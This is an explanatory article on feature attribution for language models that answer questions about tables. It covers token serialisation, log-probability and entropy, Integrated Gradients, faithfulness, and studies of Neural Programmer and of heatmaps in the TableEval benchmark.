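# Feature attribution for language model answers over tables

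## How a table becomes tokens and what an attribution score measures

Feature attribution is a way to explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. Researchers apply it to large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. When the input is a table and a question about it, each word, number and separator in the table gets a score, as does each word in the question. A high score on a cell suggests that the answer depended on that cell. Researchers often colour the input text by score to make a heatmap, also called a saliency map.

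Attribution scores are useful because a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. It may have seen the figure in training or picked the largest number in the table, and accuracy alone will not reveal either.

Researchers also use "attribution" for the cells that a model names when asked for its sources. *TraceBack* (Anvekar, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models prune a table, break the question into parts and list the cells that support each part. Such a list is a cell citation, which is text that a model generates and may not match how the answer came about. A feature attribution score is instead a measurement taken on the model that gave the answer.

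### From a grid to a sequence

Take a small invented table of metro systems, and the question "How many stations does the newest metro have?"

| City | Opened | Stations |
|---|---|---|
| Arden | 1987 | 42 |
| Belmont | 2015 | 8 |
| Corwin | 1994 | 65 |

The answer is 8. A person finds it by comparing the three years, choosing Belmont's row and reading the last column. Anvekar and colleagues call a cell such as the 8 explicit because its value appears in the answer. They call cells such as the years implicit because they are needed to reach the answer but don't appear in it.

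A language model takes in one sequence of text, so somebody has to write the grid out first. This step is serialisation. In Markdown, a plain-text notation, the table becomes:

```
| City | Opened | Stations |
|---|---|---|
| Arden | 1987 | 42 |
| Belmont | 2015 | 8 |
| Corwin | 1994 | 65 |
```

As a Python dictionary it becomes:

```
{"columns": ["City", "Opened", "Stations"], "rows": [["Arden", "1987", "42"], ["Belmont", "2015", "8"], ["Corwin", "1994", "65"]]}
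```

Software called a tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or one or more digits. Tokenisers differ in how they split numbers. Borisova, Barth and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Table Understanding and (Multimodal) LLMs* that the model Mistral-Nemo splits every number into single digits, while Llama-3 often uses three-digit tokens and so cuts off the last digit of a year. The year 2015 is therefore four tokens for Mistral-Nemo but may be two, "201" and "5", for Llama-3.

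Suppose a tokeniser gives every name, digit, separator and line break its own token. The Belmont row in Markdown then reads:

```
[|] [Belmont] [|] [2] [0] [1] [5] [|] [8] [|] [line break]
```

One token separates Belmont's year from its station count. Eight tokens separate Belmont's year from Arden's, although those two cells are also adjacent in the grid. This gap grows with the width of the table. With twenty columns and about five tokens per cell, including the separator, vertically adjacent cells are about 100 tokens apart, and a cell in the fiftieth row is about 5,000 tokens from its column header. The same is true of the dictionary, which also goes row by row. Serialisation therefore keeps each row as continuous text but splits up each column, so the model has to count separators to recover the column.

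How much flattening harms a model's performance is not settled. Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *How to Utilize Complementary Vision-Text Information for 2D Structure Understanding*, argue that flattening weakens the links between rows and columns. They used a task that isolates position, in which the model is given a cell's content and must name its row and column. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, was correct in 43.0% of cases from serialised text but only 39.5% from an image of the table, which keeps the grid intact, so flattening cannot be the only cause of its errors.

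Some notations preserve more of a table's structure than others. *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025), a survey, names Markdown as the most common choice and notes that HTML and LaTeX may preserve more structure but use more tokens. JSON often repeats the column name in every row ("Opened": 2015), whereas Markdown and LaTeX give it once at the top. In *TABQAWORLD* (2026), JSON was slightly more accurate, and the paper's explanation is that a header given only once is harder to use from deep inside a long table. Extra markers can also be added, as in one scheme from *Structural Deep Encoding for Table Question Answering* (2025) that puts the row number at the start of each row.

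The text format of a table usually changes accuracy by a few points, and the effect depends on the model. On the telecommunications tables of *TeleTables* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B answered 85.6% of questions correctly from HTML and 83.6% from JSON or Markdown, while the Llama models did best with Markdown, which used 42% fewer tokens than HTML. Borisova and colleagues found a gap of at most about 4% between four text formats. *LTEM* (2026) compared six formats and found that their ranking changed from one dataset to the next.

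The table's format also determines which tokens can receive an attribution score. If the word "Opened" occurs three times, its influence may be split across the three occurrences. Pipes, quotation marks and brackets get scores too, even though they aren't part of any cell.

### Log-probability and entropy

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given everything so far, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer Y = y₁, y₂, … to an input X follows from the chain rule of probability, as Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, set out:

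P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | X, y₁) × P(y₃ | X, y₁, y₂) × …

Researchers usually work with the logarithms of token probabilities, because adding them is easier than multiplying many small numbers. If a model answers "8 stations" with a probability of 0.80 for "8" and 0.95 for "stations" (invented figures), the whole answer has a probability of 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. Its log-probability, in natural logarithms, is −0.22 − 0.05 = −0.27. A log-probability of zero means certainty, and more negative values mean less confidence.

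This number is a limited measure of confidence for two reasons. Each additional token adds a term that is zero or negative, so a long answer scores lower than a short one even when the model is equally confident in the facts. The number also covers only one wording of the answer. The model splits probability among "8", "eight" and "Belmont has 8", which all agree, so each wording can score low even when the model is confident in the figure.

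Entropy describes the whole set of options, where log-probability looks only at the token that the model wrote. For options with probabilities p₁, p₂, … it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in units called bits. If "8" has probability 0.97 and three other tokens have 0.01 each, H is 0.24 bits. If all four have 0.25, it is 2 bits. The two measures can come apart. Let "8" have probability 0.5. If the other half sits on a single rival, the entropy is 1 bit, and if it spreads evenly over fifty tokens the entropy is 3.8 bits, yet the log-probability of "8" is the same in both cases. The formula works for any distribution, and researchers also apply it to the way a model divides its attention over a table.

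### A score for what?

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, defines the most common form of attribution as a list of numbers a₁, …, aₙ, one for each of the n input tokens, where aᵢ estimates the importance of token i to the model's prediction. The definition in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) also allows scores for sentences or other stretches of the input, so table cells can be scored too. Under both definitions, the user of a method must still choose the target, which is the quantity the scores should explain.

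The simplest target is one output token, such as the "8". An answer of several tokens yields several lists of scores, which *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), a software toolkit for attribution, arranges as a matrix with a row for each input token and a column for each output token. The answer's earlier tokens count as input for the later ones, so the scores can differ a good deal from one column to the next. In an example from *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024), a model continues "To innovate one should" with "think outside the box". The word "innovate" matters most for "think", which has a probability of 0.5. After that, the importance moves to the earlier words of the idiom. Similarly, when a model copies a long number from a cell, the first digit may depend on finding the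 cell, and the later ones partly on the digits before them.

The target can also be the whole answer. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, as computed above for "8 stations". This gives one list of scores per answer and is easier to read, but it combines the answer tokens that state the fact with those that supply the phrasing.

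The third option is the difference between two answers. Yin and Neubig (2022) introduced it for language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. In one example, GPT-2 completed "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary scores were mostly highest for "from", the word just before the gap, because it requires a verb in "-ing". In the scores for "barking" rather than "crying", the word "dog" stood out. Yin and Neubig also tested the idea on pairs of sentences where grammar determines which earlier word should matter. Contrastive scores matched that word better than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between that word and the gap.

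That last result gives some reason to prefer contrastive targets for tables, where the deciding cell can be thousands of tokens away, though Yin and Neubig worked with single sentences. In the metro example, with the plain target "8", everything that made a number likely gets credit, including the words "How many". The difference between "8" and "6", the first digit of Corwin's 65, cancels most of that credit and leaves whatever made the model choose Belmont over Corwin, which should be the years if the model reasoned properly.

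Whatever the target, a score concerns only the input. Bau Lab's course notes on attribution, *Week 7*, explain that these methods indicate what a model used but not how it processed it. All three years could score high whether the model compared them or did something else with them.

### Three families of methods

Each token enters a language model as an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Because the model is one long calculation, gradient methods can compute the slope of the target with respect to each number, which is how fast the target would change if that number rose slightly. Input x Gradient multiplies the slope by the number itself, and Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a path from an uninformative baseline input to the real one. Both methods score every number in the embedding, so these scores must be combined into one per token. *A Multilingual Perspective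 Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares two common ways to do this, the mean and the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Unlike the mean, the norm discards the sign, so it doesn't show whether a token made the answer more or less likely.

Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the output changes. The simplest, occlusion, removes or replaces a token or a cell, runs the model again and records how far the probability of the answer falls. Shapley methods do this for many combinations of tokens and average the results. Shilpika and colleagues instead hide a token by averaging over its possible replacements, weighted by how likely each one is. Their score is the logarithm of the answer's probability with the token divided by its probability without it, so a score of 1 in natural logarithms means that the token made the answer about 2.7 times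 as likely. Perturbation is easy to understand but takes a lot of computation, since occluding each cell of a table with a thousand cells requires a thousand extra runs for one question. The altered inputs can also be unnatural, because few tables in a model's training data are missing a cell in the middle.

Attention methods use attention weights, which the model already computes. A model contains many attention heads, units that each gather information from earlier tokens. A head's attention weights are the shares it draws from each of those tokens, and they add up to one. Collecting them takes almost no extra computation, but different heads do different jobs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues show a model answering a question about a football report, where one head put high weight on the three field-goal distances mentioned in the answer while two others put high weight on apparently unrelated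 passages. They report that a plain average over all heads can be quite inaccurate as an attribution. Their method learns how much each head should count from a set of perturbation experiments, and then performs about as well as methods that perturb every new example.

The families also differ in who can use them. Gradients and attention weights exist only inside the running model, so computing them requires access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Outsiders don't have that access for closed models, which a company offers only through its own interface. Anvekar and colleagues ran most of their comparison on OpenAI's GPT-4o but had to switch to an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, for the baseline that scores cells with gradients and attention.

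Anyone can perturb the input of a model that accepts text, without access to its weights. But a graded score requires the probability of the answer, which companies do not always provide. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quoted an error message for GPT-5 models stating that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* on Google's forum, a user reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. These are individual users' reports, and the settings may change. Without probabilities, one can still check whether removing a cell changes the answer, or how often it does so over repeated runs. This measure is coarser because a cell may considerably affect the answer's probability without changing the answer.

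### From token scores to cell scores

Most methods score tokens, but people ask about cells, so the token scores have to be merged into a score for each cell. This merging, which Sarti and colleagues describe as an "often overlooked" step, can determine which cell scores highest.

Suppose a tokeniser splits numbers into digits, and a method has scored the metro table's tokens for the answer "8". All the numbers here are invented. The four tokens of Belmont's year, 2015, score 0.02, 0.30, 0.01 and 0.07. The single token of its station count, 8, scores 0.25.

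| Cell | Token scores | Sum | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.02, 0.30, 0.01, 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Summing the token scores ranks the year as most important to the answer, but averaging the same scores from the same model ranks the station count first by a wide margin.

Summing a cell's token scores favours cells with many tokens, such as long names and, for models that split numbers into digits, large figures. Averaging penalises those cells, because uninformative tokens dilute the score of the one that matters. When a method's scores add up to a known total, as those of Integrated Gradients do, the sum is the cell's share of that total. Taking the largest single score is less sensitive to length but ignores the cell's other tokens. The code of Inseq (2023) offers all of these rules, and its default for a span of tokens is to keep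 the score furthest from zero.

*Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) scored worked examples in a prompt and found the same overall trends whether it summed the token scores or took the maximum. Table cells seem harder to score because they range from one digit to a full sentence. The effect of summing or taking the maximum also depends on the tokeniser. One model splits 2015 into four tokens and another into two, so comparing their summed cell scores partly compares how they split numbers.

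### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap can be judged on plausibility and on faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either quality without the other. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

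A heatmap over a table can look right without showing what the model used. The relevant cells are usually obvious, so it is tempting to judge a heatmap by whether it highlights them. If it highlights 2015 and 8, it looks correct, but the model might have chosen Belmont because it had the smallest station count, and an unfaithful method could still highlight the year. Faithful scores can also look wrong. A careful person would mark all three years as evidence, since finding the newest metro means checking each of them. But Belmont is still the newest in the table if Corwin's 1994 is deleted, so occlusion may give that cell a score near zero and accurately reflect the model's behaviour.

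The two qualities therefore need separate tests. To test plausibility, researchers compare the scores with gold cells, which human annotators marked as the evidence for an answer. Faithfulness is harder to test because nobody can observe the model's reasoning directly. Sun describes the usual substitutes, in which researchers either remove the highest-scoring tokens and see whether the model loses confidence in its answer, or keep only those tokens and see whether the answer stays the same. When Sun compared several kinds of highlighting, the best kind on most measures still showed a trade-off between the removal test and agreement with human annotators. High agreement with gold cells is thus weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

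Many such comparisons test whether a score ranks one group above another. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a gold cell, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two gold cells score 0.4 and 0.1 and two other cells score 0.2 and 0.05, the gold cell scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC can also measure how well log-probability or entropy separates a model's correct answers from its wrong ones.

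## The 2018 test of Neural Programmer

In *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) computed attribution scores for three models that answered questions about images, passages of text and tables respectively. They then altered the inputs to test whether the scores had identified real weaknesses. The table model, Neural Programmer, is long out of date, but it is still a useful first case because it answers by choosing operations from a fixed list, so anyone can check whether each choice was right.

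### How Neural Programmer answers a question

*Neural Programmer* (Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever, 2015) introduced the model and applied it to synthetic tables. *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* (Neelakantan, Le and colleagues, 2016) adapted it to WikiTableQuestions, a dataset of 22,033 questions that crowd workers wrote about 2,108 Wikipedia tables. *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (2015) introduced the dataset. None of the test tables appear in training, so a model has to handle column names that were not in its training data.

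Neural Programmer builds a short program, similar to a database query, and runs it on the table. Every program has four steps. At each step the model chooses one of 15 operators and one column, though some operators ignore the column. It also keeps track of which rows are selected, starting with all of them. These are the operators that matter here:

| Operator | Effect |
|---|---|
| max | keeps the selected row with the highest value in the chosen column |
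| first | keeps the topmost selected row |
| prev | moves the selection up by one row |
| select | keeps rows whose entry in the chosen column appears in the question |
| mfe | keeps rows with the chosen column's most frequent entry |
| count | returns the number of selected rows |
| print | returns the selected rows' entries in the chosen column |
| reset | selects all rows again, or does nothing if they are all selected |

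For the metro question in the previous section, a correct program would be reset, reset, max (Opened), print (Stations). The third step keeps Belmont's row, and the fourth returns 8.

The model makes each choice by assigning probabilities. One neural network reads the question word by word and turns it into a list of numbers, q. Another summarises the choices made so far as a second list, hₜ. In the 2015 version, the probabilities of the operators at step t are

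softmax(U tanh(W[q; hₜ]))

where W and U are tables of learned numbers, U has one row for each operator, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. A similar formula gives the probabilities of the columns. During training the model blends all the operators in proportion to their probabilities, which keeps the calculation smooth enough for gradients. At test time it simply takes the most probable one.

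Neelakantan and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers, without showing it any correct programs. This saved a lot of annotation, but training also rewarded any program that happened to produce the right answer. The model reached 34.1% accuracy on the development questions, which was respectable in 2016, when an ordinary network that generated its answer token by token reached 8.9% on the shorter examples. Mudrakarta and colleagues trained their own copy, which reached 33.5%, the baseline for all their later figures.

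### Integrated Gradients and the empty question

To explain the model's choices, they used Integrated Gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). Let F(x) be the probability of the chosen operator or column given the input x, and let x′ be an uninformative baseline input. The score of input number i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

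As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real question. The integral averages the slope of F along that line, and the factor in front multiplies this average by the distance input i has moved.

Averaging matters because a network's output often levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function f that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so Input x Gradient gives x a score of zero even though f depends only on x. With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope, 0.5, by the distance of 2 and gives x a score of 1.

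That is also the amount by which f changed, which is true in general. The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

This property is called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise developers to check the total and add points if it is off. The check catches numerical errors but not a badly chosen baseline, because completeness holds for every baseline.

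Mudrakarta and colleagues used an empty question as the baseline. They replaced each word with the padding that fills unused positions in the model's input, and left the table intact. They also set two additional inputs to zero. These inputs, called column priors, bias the model towards columns that match the question. The prior cm appears to mark matches with column names and tm those with table entries.

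With this baseline, the scores explain why the model's choice for a question differs from the choice it would make for the same table with no question. They can show that a word pushed the model towards an operator, but not how much the cells contributed, because the cells are the same in x and x′ and their influence is already part of F(x′). Any input that equals its baseline value scores zero, since the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a patient with a blood sugar level of 0. With a baseline of all zeros, that reading gets no importance, although it would be fatal.

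The analysis includes the table indirectly through the column priors, which depend on both the question and the table. But a high score for a prior doesn't show how much is due to the question and how much to the table.

### "Which nation earned the most gold medals?"

For this question Neural Programmer chose reset, prev, first, print (nation), and its answer was correct. An invented medal table shows how:

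| Nation | Gold | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Avaria | 9 | 20 |
| Brenland | 7 | 24 |
| Corvia | 2 | 5 |
| All nations | 18 | 49 |

After "reset", all four rows are selected. "Prev" moves the selection up by one row, which leaves the top three and drops the totals. "First" keeps Avaria, and "print" returns its name. The program never compares gold medal counts. It works because the rows are already sorted by gold and the winner is not in the last row. If Corvia were at the top, the program would return Corvia. Applying "max" to the gold column, with the totals row excluded, would return Avaria regardless of row order.

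With an empty question, the model chose "max" at the third step, applied to the column of total medals. So reading the question led it to replace "max" with "first". These are the scores for that choice:

| Input | Score for "first" |
|---|---|
| which | −0.21 |
| nation | −0.42 |
| earned | −0.28 |
| the | −0.09 |
| most | −0.62 |
| gold | 0.98 |
| medals | −0.23 |
| marker for a column match (cm_token) | −0.10 |
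| column prior tm | 0.00 |
| column prior cm | 1.96 |
| Sum | 0.99 |

By completeness, the question raised the probability of "first" by 0.99. The individual scores are not percentages of that rise, because some are negative and the prior's score of 1.96 is larger than any possible change in a probability.

Mudrakarta and colleagues conclude that the word "gold" triggers "first". The scores support this only in part, because the column prior contributed twice as much as "gold". A person would expect "most" to call for "max", and it is one of two triggers for "max" in the authors' list of the words that most often trigger each operator. Here the word did affect the model, lowering the probability of "first" as it should have, but the prior and "gold" outweighed it.

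The scores also do not explain how "gold" and the prior interacted, because Integrated Gradients does not address interactions between inputs, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who reads the program can see without the scores that "first" is the wrong operator for a question about what has the most of something. Attribution added a guess about which inputs had caused the mistake.

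In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) call a program spurious if it gives the right answer but doesn't express the meaning of the question. Neelakantan and colleagues had already noticed some spurious programs in their results. For example, for the question "what team is listed previous to belgium?", the model produced a program that works only if one entry in the table matches "belgium".

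Training on spurious programs also lowers accuracy. *It was the training data pruning too!* (2018), a companion paper by the same four authors, examined a different system, which learned from example programs. It reached 43.3% accuracy when the spurious examples were filtered out beforehand and 36.3% when they were left in.

### What the model does without a question

In the gold-medal example, every input has a score of zero for "prev" because the model also chose "prev" for the empty question, and the paper assigns zeros whenever the two choices agree. The zeros don't mean that "prev" had no effect on the program. When the table alone settles the choice, there is no difference from the empty-question baseline to attribute to the inputs.

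"Did the Model Understand the Question?" reports the program that Neural Programmer produced for each of 320 tables when the question was left empty. It calls this the table-specific default program. The default was "reset, reset, max, print" for 109 tables and "reset, prev, max, print" for another 68, so two programs account for more than half of the tables.

The authors then used Integrated Gradients to score column names instead of question words. For the default with "prev", the most common names included "rank", "total", "bronze", "gold", "silver" and "nation", which are typical of medal tables. Their explanation is that many medal tables in the training data end with a row of totals, and the model learned to drop the last row when a table has such column names. Because this depends on the names and not on the entries, the model drops a real nation when the table has no totals row.

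On average, 36.9% of the operators that the model chose for real questions matched the default for the same table. The paper presents this as evidence that the model relies heavily on the table. The figure is hard to interpret, though, because every default program on the paper's list starts with "reset" and nearly all end with "print". Many correct programs do too, so a match at those steps need not mean that the model ignored the question. The medal tables are better evidence because their default includes a specific operator that is wrong for some tables.

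### Testing what the scores suggested

The next tests changed the inputs in ways that should affect accuracy if the attribution scores were right. The first measured overstability, the tendency of a model to keep its answer when a change to the input should alter it. For example, the study's image model answered "very" both when asked how symmetrical the white bricks of a building were and when asked how spherical they were.

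The test measured Neural Programmer's accuracy after deleting every word from the questions except the few that most often had the highest attribution score. The model kept more than half of its original accuracy with five items: "many", "number", "after", "total" and tm_token, a marker that preprocessing adds when the question matches something in the table.

It is not very surprising that the model kept half its accuracy with so few words. Neelakantan and colleagues had found that 22.1% of the model's correct answers came from programs that select matching rows and count them. "Many", "number" and "total" trigger "count", and tm_token triggers "select", so these few items are enough to produce this common kind of program. The 2018 test also kept the column priors, which carry information from the deleted words. Half of the original accuracy is only about 17% of the questions, and the model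 would probably have answered some of those correctly with no words at all, just as the image model kept 44.3% of its accuracy on empty questions.

The phrase attacks are more convincing. Each attack added a phrase to the beginning or end of every question. The phrases add nothing to a question's meaning but contain trigger words. "Not", for example, is a trigger for "next", "last" and "min", and "same" is a trigger for "next" and "mfe". For comparison, the test also added phrases made of words that had received low scores.

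| Phrase | Accuracy at the beginning | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| in not a lot of words | 20.6% | 10.0% |
| if its all the same | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| in not many words | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| one way or another | 23.5% | 20.0% |
| do you know (control) | 31.2% | 29.5% |
| please answer (control) | 32.3% | 30.7% |

Together, the four attack phrases reduced accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, and the two control phrases reduced it to 27.1%. These combined figures count a question as correct only if the model answers every version of it correctly. Four phrases give the model more chances to fail than two, so a fairer comparison is between the controls and the first two attack phrases, which alone reduced accuracy to 5.6%. The attack phrases are longer than the controls, which may explain part of the remaining gap. Length probably doesn't explain most of it, because "one way or another" is only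 one word longer than "do you know" and reduced accuracy much more.

A third test removed stop words, common words such as "a", "at" and "the", from the questions. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered the operator "next", and the model gave a wrong answer without it. Overall, removing stop words lowered accuracy from 33.5% to 28.5%. The test changed only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so accuracy could only fall. Even so, about 85% of those answers stayed correct, which fits poorly with the paper's broader claim that content-free words influence the choice of operators more than nouns and adjectives do. The hand-picked list of stop words also includes "only" and "sorted", which can change what a question means.

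The last test returned to row order by running the model on altered tables that Pasupat and Liang had created to expose spurious programs. Accuracy fell to 23%. The paper presents this as a measure of how much the model depends on row order, but the alterations did more than reorder the rows. Pasupat and Liang filled each column with cells drawn at random from the same column, which broke up the original rows, and they kept sorted columns sorted. If that rule covers columns that run from high to low, the gold column of a medal table would stay in order and "first" would still find the right nation. The test would then miss the mistake that prompted it. Pasupat and Liang also collected the new answers from crowd workers and report some errors among them, which may account for part of the drop. The result is good evidence that some of the model's correct answers came from spurious programs,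 but it doesn't show how many depended on row order.

Each of these tests used attribution to form a hypothesis, then changed the input to check it. The phrase attacks are the best example because the attribution scores predicted which phrases would do damage and which would do little. Mudrakarta and colleagues regard the attacks as empirical support for Integrated Gradients. That is reasonable for the overall pattern of trigger words, which they collected from many questions, but the attacks provide little evidence that any single score, such as the 0.98 for "gold", is accurate.

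The scores also helped generate hypotheses, since few people would have thought to test "in not a lot of words" without them. Sundararajan and colleagues also examined scores for a simpler model that predicted what type of answer a question from WikiTableQuestions called for. They found that the name "charles" triggered predictions of yes-or-no answers.

### What does not carry over to current models

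Accuracy on WikiTableQuestions has more than doubled since then. Neural Programmer answered 34.2% of the test questions correctly, while *MoCA-Agent* (Abdallah, Elmadany and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.4% for a system built on Qwen3.6-27B, an open language model.

The clearest evidence in the 2018 study was the name of an operator. Most current language models answer in free text, so there is no choice between "first" and "max" to attribute. If such a model writes "Avaria", the answer looks the same whether the model compared the gold medals or copied the top row. Attribution can still score the words and cells that contributed to the token "Avaria", but the output no longer includes the operation that connected them.

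A model that answers in free text may also first write that Avaria won nine gold medals and then take its final answer from that sentence instead of the table. Walker and Ewetz point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) that scores linking the answer directly to the prompt miss this indirect influence. They score the influence of every earlier token on every later one and trace the paths back to the prompt, which improved faithfulness by up to 40% on average. They set negative scores to zero to keep the calculation stable, which would have erased the −0.62 for "most" in the gold-medal example.

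The baseline also needs rethinking. In a current model, the table and the question are part of the same sequence, so researchers can blank out either one. Blanking the table gives its cells their own attribution scores. Researchers still have to choose what to use as the blank. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) found that for models such as BERT, which learn by filling in hidden words, the mask token that marks a hidden word gave much better explanations than padding, which the 2018 study used. Models that write from left to right usually have no mask token.

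Some recent systems again produce explicit programs. MoCA-Agent answers by writing and running Python code. The system in *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (2024) works through a series of database commands and records which rows and columns each one used. A reader can check such a program for a step that simply takes the first row, much as with Neural Programmer. Somebody has to do this checking because, as Abdallah and colleagues warn, a program can run without errors and still use the wrong cell or formula. The record also shows only what the program did, not why the language model wrote "first row" instead of "highest value". The model wrote each command token by token, so explaining that choice raises the same difficulties as explaining any other text it generates.

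The interventions are easier to transfer because they work even on closed models. Anyone can add an empty phrase to a question, delete the whole question, or reorder the table's rows. According to the survey *Table Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), systems based on language models remain vulnerable to row reordering.

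## The 2025 heatmap study of two models on six table questions

Seven years after the Neural Programmer study, Borisova and colleagues applied attribution to language models that answer in free text. They made heatmaps for two open models on six table tasks and showed each model's log-probabilities beside them. The heatmaps were a small part of a study comparing how well models handle scientific tables and tables from other sources.

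### The TableEval benchmark

The study introduced the TableEval benchmark, which combines 3,017 tables and 11,312 tasks from five existing datasets. The tables come from research papers, Wikipedia and companies' annual reports. Nearly all are available as an image, a Python dictionary, HTML, XML and LaTeX. About 80% of the tasks are questions from the ComTQA dataset, which Google's Gemini Pro generated. In the other tasks, the model produces a piece of text. For example, it fills in the blanks in a sentence about a table in LogicNLG, and summarises a table's main findings in SciGen.

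The nine models in the study did worse on scientific tables, averaging 0.15 compared with 0.36 on the others. These scores are ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the gap probably comes from the tasks, whose difficulty Borisova and colleagues also name as a possible cause. On ComTQA questions, which appear in both halves of the benchmark, the scores were close, at 0.14 for biomedical papers and 0.17 for annual reports. The highest average was 0.52 on LogicNLG, which uses only Wikipedia tables and gives the model most of the reference sentence in the prompt.

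The heatmaps cover the open text-only models with the best and worst scores: Mistral-Nemo, with 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and Llama-3.2, with 3 billion. Their average ROUGE-L scores were 0.27 and 0.18. Llama's answers were also about 50% longer, which lowers this word-overlap score even when the facts are right.

### How the study made its heatmaps

The study used Inseq, the attribution toolkit by Sarti and colleagues. Inseq normally has a model generate an answer, then scores the input for each token of that answer. It can also score the input for an existing text, and Borisova and colleagues used this mode on answers the models had already given.

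At each step, Inseq can also calculate other numbers from the model's output, such as the log-probability of the next token or the entropy over all possible tokens. It returns these separately from the attribution scores, so the log-probabilities in the study would have been the same with any attribution method, or with none.

An example from Sarti and colleagues shows how the two measurements differ. A model translating "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch wrote "zijn" (his) for "her", with a probability of 0.65. The word "teacher" had a score of only 0.03 for this choice, while the model's earlier word "leraar" (male teacher) had 0.13. The probability indicates that the model was fairly confident in its mistake, and the scores suggest that the mistake came from "leraar".

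Borisova and colleagues chose Input x Gradient because it needs little computation and because they consider it more faithful than attention weights. Let xᵢⱼ be number j in the embedding of input token i, and let Fₜ be the model's output for answer token t. The score of that number is

sᵢⱼ(t) = xᵢⱼ × ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢⱼ

The study averages the scores to get one value per input token. For an answer of T tokens and embeddings of d numbers, a plain average over both would be

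aᵢ = (1 / Td) × Σₜ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ(t)

A single heatmap then covers the whole answer, so a bright cell may have contributed only to a phrase such as "Based on the provided table", not to the number the reader wants to check.

### The saturation problem

Input x Gradient measures the slope only at the actual input, so it fails where the output has levelled off. In the previous section's example from Sundararajan and colleagues, F(x) = min(x, 1). At x = 2, Input x Gradient gives the input a score of 0, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives it a score of 1. At x = 0.5, where F is still rising, both methods give 0.5.

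This problem arises easily in tables because they often contain the same information twice. Suppose either of two cells is enough for the answer, so that F = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), and both inputs are 1. The sum is 2, so the slope of F is 0 with respect to each input, and Input x Gradient scores both cells 0. Removing either cell alone leaves F at 1, so occlusion also scores each cell 0. Integrated Gradients gives each cell 0.5.

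A model's confidence can have a similar effect. Language models compute a raw score for every next token and convert these scores into probabilities with softmax. If a token has probability p, the slope of p with respect to the token's own raw score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. So if the target is a probability, answer tokens the model is sure of tend to add less to the averaged heatmap than uncertain ones. Using the raw score as the target avoids this particular effect.

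Borisova and colleagues noticed that positive scores were sparse in their main example and attributed this to saturation and perhaps the long prompt. They could have checked this by running Integrated Gradients, which Inseq also includes, on the same answers.

### Questions with a single answer

The two models gave these answers to the four ComTQA questions, with every table in dictionary format:

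| Question | Correct answer | Mistral-Nemo | Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in routing revenue, 2013 to 2014 | decrease of 94.1 | decrease of 94.1 | decrease of 42.0 |
| US income in 2013 | 914.9 | 914.9 | 1,153.3 |
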